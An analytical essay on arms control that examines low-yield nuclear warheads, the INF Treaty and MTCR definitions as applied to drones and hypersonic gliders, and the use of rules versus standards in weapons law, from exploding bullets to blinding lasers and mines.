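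### The five-kiloton law and the W76-2

In 1991 two analysts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory proposed new nuclear weapons with yields of 10, 100 and 1,000 tons of TNT for use against regional dictators. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal 1994 with a provision named after its members John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse. It barred research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield of less than five kilotons (5,000 tons).

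Spratt-Furse was a different sort of limit from "no nuclears". Five kilotons is no more natural a stopping place than four or six, and the law applied only to the United States. It also did not cover existing US weapons, some of which crews could set to a fraction of a kiloton. The Bush administration argued that the law discouraged scientists from even exploring ideas, and Congress repealed it in November 2003 but still required its own approval before engineers could develop a new low-yield weapon. The next new low-yield warhead came more than 15 years later.

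That warhead was the W76-2, which the Trump administration requested in 2018. Most American warheads work in two stages, with a fission "primary" setting off a much larger fusion "secondary". The plan, which the acting head of the government's weapons agency discussed in Defense Daily's *‘W76 Mod 2’ Would Be NNSA’s New Low-Yield Sub-Launched Warhead*, was to alter a small number of existing submarine warheads so that only the primary would explode. Independent analysts estimate the yield at about five kilotons, compared with about 90 for the standard version. The Navy received a small number in fiscal 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

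The same 2018 policy review called for a nuclear cruise missile that ships or submarines could launch. The Biden administration tried to cancel it in 2022, arguing that the W76-2 already met the need, while the Navy objected to the cost and the late delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear-Armed Sea-Launched Cruise Missile (SLCM-N)*. Congress kept the programme going. The latest defence act sets a target of 2034 for bringing the missile into service and requires a limited number by September 2032, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. In April 2026 Brandon Williams, the head of the weapons agency, said that the missile's warhead was ahead of schedule (ExchangeMonitor's *Williams* (2026)). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* explains that the White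 House had requested no regular money for the warhead in fiscal 2027 because the agency was still spending $2 billion from the previous year.

### The argument that small warheads fill a gap

If Russia were losing a conventional war against NATO and fired one small warhead at an airbase, an American president who had only large warheads would have to either kill a great many people in reply or back down. If Russian leaders expected him to back down, the threat to retaliate would not deter them. American aircraft in Europe already carry bombs with low-yield settings, but they need time to prepare and may not get through Russian air defences. A submarine's missile would arrive within about half an hour.

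The argument depends on Goddard and Larkin's distinction between two things that make a threat work, the harm retaliation would do and the chance that it will happen. A smaller warhead reduces the harm and raises the chance. James Mattis, then Secretary of Defense, had that chance in mind in 2018 when he argued that the United States needed to be able to "respond in kind".

Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, extends the case to what happens after the first nuclear explosion. Critics say that fear stops governments from starting a nuclear war but could not keep one limited. Costlow, a former Pentagon official, sees no reason for this fear to vanish once a war begins, and thinks that seeing real nuclear damage might strengthen it. He argues that a nuclear war could stay limited if both sides believe it can, both prefer that to a general war,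 and at least one can convince the other that it has this preference. Weapons that leaders can use selectively make the third condition easier to meet.

Paul Nitze's old objection that three weapons would bring six in reply and then twelve applies here. Costlow claims only that restraint is possible, and he sets aside whether commanders could still communicate with their forces. Even so, the argument about the gap is strong on its own terms, because it concerns what to do when someone else has already crossed the line and does not require the United States to cross first. American policy was broader than this argument, though, because in the 2018 review the government kept the option of using nuclear weapons first after a severe non-nuclear attack.

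### The argument that small warheads make use thinkable

William Perry, Secretary of Defense in the 1990s, told the Senate in 2017 that he had never been able to imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. General James Cartwright, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said in an interview that greater precision could make the weapons more usable.

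Goddard and Larkin's figures show why. The Minuteman III missile has a yield of 300 kilotons and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can have a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minutemen and perhaps as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons. The estimate assumes that the bombs explode in the air, which limits fallout, and they warn that radiation and fire remain unpredictable. But a president who believed the lower figure would lose one of the main reasons never to order a nuclear strike.

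A submarine-launched missile carrying the low-yield W76-2 warhead looks the same on radar as one carrying full-size warheads, so Russian officers would have to guess which was coming. In the repeated game, Russia could therefore respond to a small strike as if it were a much larger one.

Goddard and Larkin raise the possibility that precise warheads could shift the line against nuclear use. Campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as inhumane and indiscriminate, and 122 states backed a treaty banning them in 2017. Supporters of precise warheads can answer that theirs are neither. If that reply persuaded people, the important distinction would be between precise and imprecise weapons, and precise nuclear explosions could be considered acceptable. The new limit would be a matter of degree, so two enemies would have to agree, soon after an attack, on how precise and how small the bomb had been.

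The same features that make a small warhead tempting to use also make it credible as a threat, because an enemy thinks the president is more willing to use it. Whether small warheads make first use more likely therefore depends on which danger is greater, an enemy who doubts that the United States would reply or an American leader who sees a low-risk option in a crisis, and nobody has good evidence on either.

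### Russian doctrine and threats

Russia is commonly estimated to have between 1,000 and 2,000 battlefield nuclear weapons, many more than the United States. In its 2020 doctrine, it reserved the right to use nuclear weapons against a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state." In November 2024 it loosened the condition to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity and extended it to Belarus. It also declared that it would treat an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack, a description that fit Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

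The war has tested those words several times. In September 2022 Russia announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, and President Putin said he would defend Russian territory by all available means. That autumn, American officials feared he might use a small nuclear warhead if his army in the south collapsed. Six weeks after the annexation, his troops withdrew from the city of Kherson without Russia using one. Ukrainian forces invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed long-range bombers that are part of Russia's nuclear force. Russia's stated grounds for using nuclear weapons included attacks that disrupt its ability to retaliate with them, but it responded with conventional missiles and drones.

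Russia has also tried to keep others from mistaking its conventional strikes for nuclear ones. Its Oreshnik missile can carry either kind of warhead, and Russia warned the United States about half an hour before first firing one, at Dnipro in November 2024. It fired another at western Ukraine in January 2026.

Costlow suggests several reasons for Russian restraint. Using a nuclear weapon might bring the United States into the war, make a favourable settlement harder, and lose Russia the support of China and India, whose governments had both spoken against nuclear use in 2022. Most of these reasons concern practical consequences and reputation, which makes them closer to Paul's tradition than to Tannenwald's taboo. They also apply whatever the size of the warhead. China, for example, would have had to distance itself from a ten-ton explosion in Ukraine almost as firmly as from a ten-kiloton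 one.

### What surveys find

If the line is a taboo, ordinary people should reject nuclear use even when it would work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) tested this in an experiment on Americans. Participants read an invented news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. About one in five participants preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

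The researchers concluded that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. But they found that people who opposed the strike mostly feared it would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Schelling gave the same reason for keeping a limit, and it would apply to a small warhead too.

Sagan and Valentino followed with a scenario in which the United States was at war with Iran and could either invade, losing about 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. More than half of the participants preferred the bomb, and nearly 60 per cent would have approved of it. Raising the number of civilians killed in the scenario from 100,000 to two million reduced support only a little. Lawfare reports that in separate surveys in the United States and India, support for nuclear strikes on targets without nuclear weapons ranged from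 37 to 54 per cent and was no lower when an ally or partner carried them out.

Other results point the opposite way. Americans have become less supportive of the 1945 bombings. In a poll from that year cited by War on the Rocks, 53.5 per cent backed dropping both bombs and 4.5 per cent opposed using any. In a 2015 poll, the figures were 28.5 and 14.4 per cent. In a UMass Amherst survey, 83 per cent said that a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Smetana and colleagues describe later experiments in which support fell when participants read about the laws of war or the effects of a blast.

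Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are worded. Most people reject nuclear weapons when asked about them in general, but often accept them when the choice is between using one and losing 20,000 soldiers. The scenarios also leave out much of what makes a real decision frightening, since they state how many people will die and the enemy does not retaliate.

The two most relevant findings on low-yield weapons conflict. Experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel found that support for nuclear strikes falls as expected civilian deaths rise, which implies that smaller warheads would be more acceptable. But Russians in another survey did not support even a demonstration explosion over an empty area, where no civilians would die. As far as such answers can be trusted in wartime Russia, they seem to object to nuclear weapons as such.

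Voters do not decide on nuclear use, so Smetana and colleagues tested whether public opinion influences officials. They asked 103 British members of parliament and more than 800 American and British government employees in policy jobs to advise their leader after an Iranian chemical attack had killed 4,700 of their country's troops. Some read that 81 per cent of the public supported a nuclear reply, others read that 81 per cent opposed it, and a third of the government employees read nothing about public opinion. Public support raised the share who would probably advise a nuclear strike from 34 to 57 per cent among the American officials, and from 19 to 35 per cent among the members of parliament, though the result for the members of parliament just missed statistical significance. The effect was much weaker in a scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons. Most respondents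 were far below the level at which governments make such decisions, but the shares are high enough to count against the idea that officials find nuclear use unthinkable.

### The line after six decades of small warheads

Small warheads have existed since the early 1960s, and no one has used one in war. In 1991, without a treaty, President Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's battlefield nuclear weapons from service, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts a week later. Commanders had never been comfortable with weapons like the Davy Crockett, which gave a few soldiers near the front control of a nuclear warhead.

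Blurring has affected the rules and habits around the line more than the line itself. Congress gave up its numerical limit, Russia loosened its stated conditions, and surveys show that many people would accept nuclear use for a large enough military gain. Threats have also become more routine, and each one Russia does not carry out makes its declared thresholds less believable. Russia has still kept to the older, simpler limit of not using nuclear weapons.

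How reassuring this is depends on how often leaders have been tempted to use nuclear weapons, which historians can only partly reconstruct. The W76-2 has been at sea for about six years, and no American president is known to have come close to using it. It may have helped deter Russia in 2022, as its supporters would expect, but the White House warned Moscow only of "catastrophic consequences" and did not say whether they would be nuclear.

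## Drones and hypersonic gliders that outgrew treaty definitions

Armies rarely have to ask whether a weapon is nuclear, so the limit on nuclear use needs no long definition. Missile treaties do need one, because governments want to keep most of their missiles and a treaty that bans some has to describe which ones. Engineers may later build something that the description fits badly.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whatever their warhead. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Armed drones arguably met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, though hypersonic gliders fit neither that definition nor the one for ballistic missiles.

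### The definitions of 1987

The treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) defines a ballistic missile as one with "a ballistic trajectory over most of its flight path". Its rocket burns for the first few minutes, and it then coasts to the target like a thrown stone. A cruise missile is an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up over most of its flight path by aerodynamic lift, as an aeroplane does. The ban applied to either kind if it was ground-launched and a "weapon-delivery vehicle".

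The word "most" allowed for mixed cases. A ballistic warhead could steer in its last seconds, and a cruise missile could use a small rocket to leave its launcher, without changing category.

The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance to which its owner had tested it. It defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly before its fuel ran out, measured from the point of launch "to the point of impact".

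Negotiators soon noticed that the treaty did not define "weapon-delivery vehicle", so a government might have claimed that a missile carrying a novel device instead of an ordinary warhead was exempt. In notes dated 12 May 1988, which NTI reproduces, the two governments agreed that the term covered any missile of the banned range that either side had tested or deployed "to carry or be used as a weapon", including weapons based on future technologies. The treaty therefore covered future payloads, but only on vehicles that fit the 1987 text's descriptions of a ballistic or cruise missile.

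### Applying the words to a drone and a glider

The Predator was an American propeller-driven surveillance drone that a pilot flew from the ground. In 2000, the air force began planning to arm it. A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered craft that a rocket lifts and releases at more than five times the speed of sound. It can steer as it glides through the upper atmosphere.

| Words in the treaty | Armed Predator | Hypersonic glide vehicle |
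|---|---|---|
| Ballistic trajectory over most of the flight path | No | No, if it glides for more than half the distance |
| Unmanned | Yes | Yes |
| Self-propelled | Yes | Doubtful, because it has no engine of its own |
| Aerodynamic lift over most of the flight path | Yes | Yes, in a long glide |
| Weapon-delivery vehicle | Yes, since it carries missiles | Yes |
| Range of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes | Depends on the rocket |

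The word "self-propelled" makes the glider hard to classify. One lawyer could call the rocket and glider together a cruise missile, because the combined vehicle propels itself at the start and then flies on lift. Another could answer that the rocket drops away early and the part that reaches the target has no engine. A hypersonic missile whose engine runs throughout the flight is plainly a cruise missile.

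Whether a glider counted as ballistic could depend on how its owner chose to fly it. Suppose a weapon follows a ballistic arc for 900 kilometres of a 2,000-kilometre flight and glides the rest of the way. It is ballistic for only 45 per cent of the flight, so it is not a ballistic missile under the treaty. If the crew programs a longer arc, so that the weapon is ballistic for most of the flight, the same hardware falls under the ban. The treaty treated all missiles of a type alike, so one test on the longer arc might have banned every weapon of that design. The question stayed theoretical because the treaty lapsed before either country had put a ground-launched glider of that range into service.

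Drones are the more awkward case because they meet every condition in the table. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, put drones and cruise missiles in one class of aircraft that rely on wings for lift throughout their mission. It distinguished drones as reusable, but the 1987 definition does not mention reuse.

### The quarrel over American drones

American officials saw the problem before Russia complained about it. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, the air force could fit the army's Hellfire missile to the Predator drone for as little as $485,000, but government lawyers first had to decide whether the armed drone counted as a ground-launched cruise missile. The trials were due to start on 17 November 2000, but FlightGlobal reported that the Pentagon suspended them while its lawyers considered the question. FlightGlobal's correspondent Lopez wrote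 that the treaty "effectively restricts" armed drones that take off from the ground.

The Pentagon cleared the trials that December. Its declassified memo, *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), covered both the Predator and an experimental unmanned combat jet. It warned that plans to base such combat drones in Europe would need another review. The INF ban applied everywhere, so this condition probably came from a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which the reviewers also considered.

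The reason for the clearance is less certain. Aerospaceweb's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a hobbyists' page from 2001, attributes it to the reviewers' belief that the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle" was specific enough to exclude drones. If so, the argument was weak, because the 1988 notes covered vehicles that carry weapons as well as vehicles that are weapons, and a Predator armed with a Hellfire carries one.

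Russia has objected to armed US drones under the INF Treaty since 2001. In *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry maintained that heavy combat drones "fully come under" the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile and can carry out comparable missions. The United States has replied that "missile" in the treaty meant a one-way system. In a fact sheet summarised in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), the State Department listed five armed drones, including the Predator and its larger successor the Reaper, and said all were exempt because they fly home. It added that Russian firms had been developing armed drones for years.

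The Russian reading fits the words of the definition better. Negotiators define a term so that nobody has to fall back on its everyday meaning, and they wrote "vehicle" without requiring it to be expendable. The American reading fits the rest of the treaty better:

- Every missile that it listed by name destroyed itself in use.
- The range rule assumes that the flight ends in an "impact", and a drone that comes home has none.
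- A "launcher" was a fixed launcher or a vehicle that raises and fires a missile, which does not describe a runway.

Under the American reading, a drone's legality depended heavily on whether it was designed to return. Both governments considered a drone built to crash into its target a cruise missile. The long-range attack drones that Russia and Ukraine have launched at each other since 2022 would have been illegal if the treaty had still been in force.

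### The missile that ended the treaty

The drone complaint did little to end the treaty. The treaty ended over a dispute about the 9M729, a Russian missile that everyone agreed was a cruise missile. The United States said it could fly more than 500 kilometres, and Russia denied it.

The American case involved an exception in the treaty that let a country test a missile meant for ships or aircraft to any range from a fixed launcher on land, if the launcher was used only for tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the US intelligence director, Daniel Coats, alleged in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile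 of the banned range.

Russia answered that the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists, but American and NATO officials stayed away. The display could not have settled much, because the treaty's limit was based on how far a cruise missile could fly on a full tank, which observers could not determine from a canister. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of arms control, said that even an inspection would not allow the United States to confirm the distance.

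Talks did not resolve the dispute either. The United States raised the missile with Russia more than 30 times from 2013, according to the US State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), and for over four years Russia denied that it existed. In January 2019, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia offered to demonstrate the 9M729's range if the United States showed that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The reported offer did not mention drones, which suggests that Russia cared less about them than its public complaints implied. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. It announced its withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

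The treaty's wording might have mattered more if Russia had wanted to comply. *The INF Treaty* (2019), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, says Moscow tried in 2007 to persuade other countries to accept the ban and decided to cheat because that attempt failed. Coats dated the start of the missile's development to the mid-2000s, probably before the attempt. On either account, Russia wanted a weapon that the treaty clearly forbade. When President Trump announced that he would withdraw from the treaty, he also cited China, which was building such missiles and had never joined.

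The 500-kilometre line also influenced missile design. The US Army originally designed its Precision Strike Missile for a maximum range of 499 kilometres and tested it beyond that distance in October 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned class in any region unless American ones appeared there. It dropped the promise in August 2025, citing the Precision Strike Missile among its reasons.

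### New START counted the rocket under the glider

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had the same gap for gliders. It did not cover weapons that follow a ballistic path for less than half their flight (Péczeli, 2024, *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*). But it did count intercontinental ballistic missiles, and Russia launches its Avangard glider on one, so the treaty covered Avangard without an agreed definition of a glider.

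The method works only if the treaty covers the rocket. A glider launched on a new, shorter-range booster or released from an aircraft has no counted launcher. Péczeli suggests that a successor treaty could explicitly name intercontinental ground-launched gliders, whatever their payload, or that a separate agreement could cap the number of gliders on each side. Payload matters because the United States designs its hypersonic weapons to carry conventional warheads, while Russia and China do not limit theirs to conventional warheads.

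If the treaty's counting rules did not cover a weapon, Article V let either side raise it as "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the consultative commission, and the two sides could then agree to include it. The article did not stop the other side from building the weapon during the talks.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, and the United States did not respond. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the rule that counted Avangard, and the commission in which either side could have raised newer weapons. No other treaty limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces.

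### The export limits of 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), created in 1987, is an arrangement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Category I, its most restricted group, covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, regardless of how they fly. Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to any request to buy one. The guidelines mention reconnaissance drones by name, so nobody could claim that reusable aircraft were not covered, as the United States did about the INF Treaty.

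The limits still produced odd results. Category I would exclude a drone that could carry 450 kilograms across an ocean but include a slow surveillance aircraft with a slightly larger payload. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a defence of American policy, argued that many drones "technically meet" the definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was meant to prevent. Lawyers call such a rule *over-inclusive* because it covers more cases than its purpose requires.

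Washington had proposed a change for drones in March 2018. In July 2020 it adopted a similar change as national policy and began treating selected Category I drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* listed the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, among the aircraft affected. President Biden kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

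On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports as it does sales of crewed fighters. Gordon (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, gave the F-16 as the comparison. Officials now decide each sale case by case, without a presumption against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cited a Reuters report that the change would let a Saudi request for more than 100 Reapers proceed.

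Within eight years, the United States had given three reasons why a rule on missiles should not apply to the Reaper: it returns to base, it is slow, and it resembles a fighter. Each distinction is reasonable, but none appears in the text it was meant to interpret. This would not trouble supporters of the change. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* treats exports of American drones and missiles to chosen partners as part of the solution to current threats, and calls for more radical reform of the presumption of denial. The drawback is that other members, including Russia, can reinterpret the same words for their own exports without asking anyone.

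### Three ways to draft for weapons that do not exist yet

Drafters can define a weapon by its function, as the MTCR and the usual definition of an autonomous weapon do. An INF Treaty written this way might have banned any unmanned ground-based system able to deliver a weapon between 500 and 5,500 kilometres away. That would have covered drones, gliders and the 9M729, and made arguments about lift and propulsion irrelevant. But such a definition also covers things that governments will want later. American officials decided within 13 years of signing the INF Treaty that they wanted armed drones, and if the treaty had plainly included drones, they would have had to choose between the two. Function can also be hard to observe, since an inspector can see a missile's wings more easily than its range.

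A treaty can instead leave the wording narrow and provide a way to update it. The INF Treaty allowed amendments and set up a commission that could meet at either side's request. This worked in 1988, when the two governments closed a gap over payloads five months after signing. Both wanted the treaty ratified, and neither had a weapon to protect. It failed with drones, which Russia raised in the commission for more than 15 years, because by then the United States had them and could decline to agree. An update clause is easy to accept because it doesn't commit either side to any change, but for the same reason it is weakest once one side has built the new weapon.

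Another option is a broad residual category at the end of a list, such as the "analogous liquids, materials or devices" of the 1925 gas protocol. For missiles it might read "and any similar means of delivering a weapon". That wording would clearly have covered a glider, but governments would have argued over whether a drone was "similar" to a missile, much as the French text of the protocol left them arguing over whether tear gas resembled chlorine. Governments may also refuse a category that is too open. In 1907, as flying machines improved, most of the great powers declined to renew the broadly worded ban on bombing from the air.

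Drafters could combine these methods by treating any new weapon that resembles a banned one as banned until both sides agree to exempt it. Neither the INF Treaty nor New START worked like this. A government already developing such a weapon would have a strong reason not to sign a treaty with this rule.

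## Rules, standards and numerical limits in weapons law

The INF Treaty defined missiles precisely, but governments argued over those definitions once a weapon appeared that the drafters had not imagined. Looser wording has drawbacks too. Legal theorists have compared the two approaches for decades, mostly using everyday examples such as driving.

"Drive no faster than 100 kilometres an hour" is a *rule*, because the lawmaker has fixed its content in advance. "Drive with reasonable care" is a *standard*, because someone has to settle its content case by case. According to Sullivan (1992), in *The Supreme Court, 1991 Term*, a judge applying a rule decides the case on a few facts named beforehand, such as the driver's speed in the first example, while a judge applying a standard weighs everything relevant to the law's purpose.

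A rule serves its purpose only roughly. A speed limit is over-inclusive when it catches a careful driver on an empty motorway, and under-inclusive when it misses someone driving dangerously in fog but within the limit. A standard can avoid both mistakes, but only if the person applying it is competent and honest.

### Kaplow's comparison of costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice between a rule and a standard as a question of when to work out which conduct to forbid. Lawmakers who write a rule must do this beforehand. If they write a standard, they postpone it, and lawyers, courts and the people subject to the law do some of that work each time a case comes up.

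Suppose a rule costs 100 to draft and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10 to draft and 4 to apply. After 30 applications, each has cost 130 in total. The standard is cheaper if fewer cases arise (50 against 110 for 10 cases), and the rule is cheaper if more do (1,100 against 4,010 for 1,000 cases). Lawmakers should therefore write rules for common conduct such as speeding and standards for unusual accidents.

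Kaplow distinguished whether a law is a rule or a standard from how simple it is. A tax code consists largely of rules and can run to thousands of pages, while "drive safely" is a standard only two words long. Schelling's bright lines are rules that are also simple.

### Why the model fits armies badly

Kaplow's lawmaker can impose a rule on everyone and leave courts to apply it, but governments negotiating over weapons have to persuade each other to accept one, which makes drafting expensive. If drafting costs 400 instead of 100, the rule becomes cheaper than a standard only after 130 applications. Some questions also come up rarely. For example, only a handful of laser designs have ever raised the question of whether they blind people. High drafting costs and infrequent application both favour standards.

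However, a standard needs someone to decide what it requires in particular cases. As courts decide what "reasonable care" required in one accident after another, the standard slowly becomes more definite. Weapons law has no court that regularly does this. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law, an online reference work, those who launch an attack must judge its proportionality beforehand, and courts may review their judgement afterwards. In most wars no court does so, and international tribunals have judged only a small number of attacks, usually years later.

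Enforcement mostly consists of accusations. Cohen (2008), in *Placing things in Proportion*, described how campaigners call an attack disproportionate because civilians died, while officers call it proportionate because the enemy fired first. Neither reason is the legal test, but without a judge to rule on them, both claims persist, and an enemy may act on them.

Kaplow's arithmetic can include this cost. Suppose that one in five applications of the standard ends in an accusation that costs the parties 30, through reprisals or lost restraint. Suppose also that the rule is clear enough to avoid such disputes. Each application of the standard then costs 4 + 30/5 = 10 on average, and the rule costs less overall after 10 applications instead of 30. Whether a rule is worth making therefore depends largely on how often a disagreement would lead to retaliation.

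### Seven norms and their operative words

| Subject | Operative words | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary suffering (1977 text) | weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" | Standard |
| Proportionality (1977) | harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" | Standard |
| Exploding bullets (1868) | "any projectile of a weight below 400 grammes" that explodes or burns | Rule with a number |
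| Large nuclear tests (1974) | "a yield exceeding 150 kilotons" | Rule with a number |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision" | Rule about design |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" | Rule about what sets the weapon off and its effect on a person |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | explosive submunitions "each weighing less than 20 kilograms", with exceptions | Rule with a list of technical criteria |

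The law of war was once more rule-like than it is now. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 even fixed the monthly pay of prisoners of war, at eight Swiss francs for those below sergeant and 75 for generals. Cohen argued in *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2008) that the law has since moved towards standards, partly because courts prefer them. He doubted that broad humanitarian standards protect people better, although international lawyers usually expect them to. He suggested that a court with only a strict rule to apply might have banned some measures that courts now permit within limits.

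### The two standards

The standard against unnecessary suffering has rarely settled an argument about a weapon that an army wanted. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote.

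In the late 1990s the ICRC tried to make the standard against excessive injury measurable. A group of doctors proposed that governments look at a weapon's normal effects on people and treat certain results, such as a hospital death rate above 5 per cent, as a warning that it caused excessive injury. Governments objected that the law weighs suffering against military need, so no figure about wounds alone could decide a case. The ICRC withdrew the proposal in 2001.

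Almost all countries at war also accept the principle of proportionality, according to *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, yet they dispute nearly everything about it, including how to weigh civilian deaths against military gain and whether an army must buy accurate but expensive weapons. The standard still gives a military lawyer grounds to object before an attack, which a narrow rule about one type of bomb would not. A requirement of human control over autonomous weapons would be a standard too.

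### The 400-gram limit

In 1863 Russian engineers invented a bullet that exploded on hitting something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868* recounts that in 1867 they changed it to explode on soft targets, which made it a weapon against people. Russia did not want to use the bullet or have it used against its own troops, and invited other governments to St Petersburg to ban it.

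The declaration contains both a standard and a rule. Its preamble, which the ICRC reprints, condemns weapons that "uselessly aggravate" the suffering of men already disabled. The operative clause turns this standard into a rule by banning exploding projectiles that weigh less than 400 grams. The delegates chose that figure because it was roughly the weight of the lightest exploding artillery shell of the time. They wanted to ban exploding rifle bullets, which strike one man, but keep shells, which burst among many.

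Aircraft made the declaration's weight limit obsolete. In September 1916 a British pilot shot down a German airship with a mixture of explosive and incendiary bullets, each weighing about 11 grams. The bullets were meant to ignite the airship's hydrogen, not to cause suffering. The Hague air rules drafted in 1923 would have allowed even parties to the declaration to use such ammunition by and against aircraft. Fighter aircraft have since routinely fired exploding 20-millimetre shells weighing about 100 grams.

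Governments never repealed or raised the limit, but most came to interpret it according to its purpose. A 2005 ICRC study restated it, with no weight limit, as a ban on using bullets that explode inside the human body against people. Under that wording, legality depends on the target and the user's intentions. In the late 1990s the ICRC worried about a Norwegian 12.7-millimetre round that armies bought for shooting at equipment, because tests suggested that it could explode in a body. American military lawyers approved the round because it was designed for use against equipment. The United States, which never joined the declaration, disputes even the restated ban, since many armies use such ammunition.

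The rule was also under-inclusive. By the 1890s British soldiers had bullets that caused severe wounds by flattening rather than exploding, and governments needed another declaration, in 1899, to ban them. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, still discusses the two declarations together as the humanitarian limits on bullets.

### Lasers "specifically designed" to blind

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs when the CCW parties negotiated the protocol on blinding weapons, and any of these could damage an eye. The drafters therefore banned only lasers designed to blind. They also avoided the gap that "sole object" had left in the gas declaration, by covering weapons designed to blind as their only combat function "or as one of their combat functions". The protocol exempts blindness caused incidentally by other military uses of lasers. It defines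 the injury numerically, as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to read what someone with normal sight can read at 200.

The ban on blinding lasers covers use and transfer but not possession. Even so, the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in October 1995, the month states adopted the protocol. Earlier that year, a Chinese state firm had advertised a portable laser for injuring enemy eyes, which it reportedly stopped making some years later. No one has confirmed the use of a blinding laser in battle since.

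Manufacturers turned to dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight for a short time. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq to stop drivers who ignored other warnings. Dazzlers were designed to fit the rule's definition, but they mostly serve its purpose too, because the victims can see again. However, they differ from blinding lasers in dose. A beam that is harmless at 300 metres may burn a retina at 10, and victims cannot immediately tell which kind of laser hit them. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured the eyes of two of its pilots, which China denied. Such injuries fall far short of the 20/200 threshold, so the incident did not test the rule.

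It is uncertain how much credit the wording deserves, because a weapon that blinds one soldier at a time is not obviously more useful than a rifle, and armies gave up little by renouncing it.

### Mines and cluster munitions

The 1996 protocol on mines, a revision of the 1980 protocol, defined an anti-personnel mine as "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near. A government could have argued that its mine had another main purpose. The drafters of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty removed "primarily". Their definition depends on what sets the mine off and whether it will injure or kill someone, regardless of its size, shape or materials.

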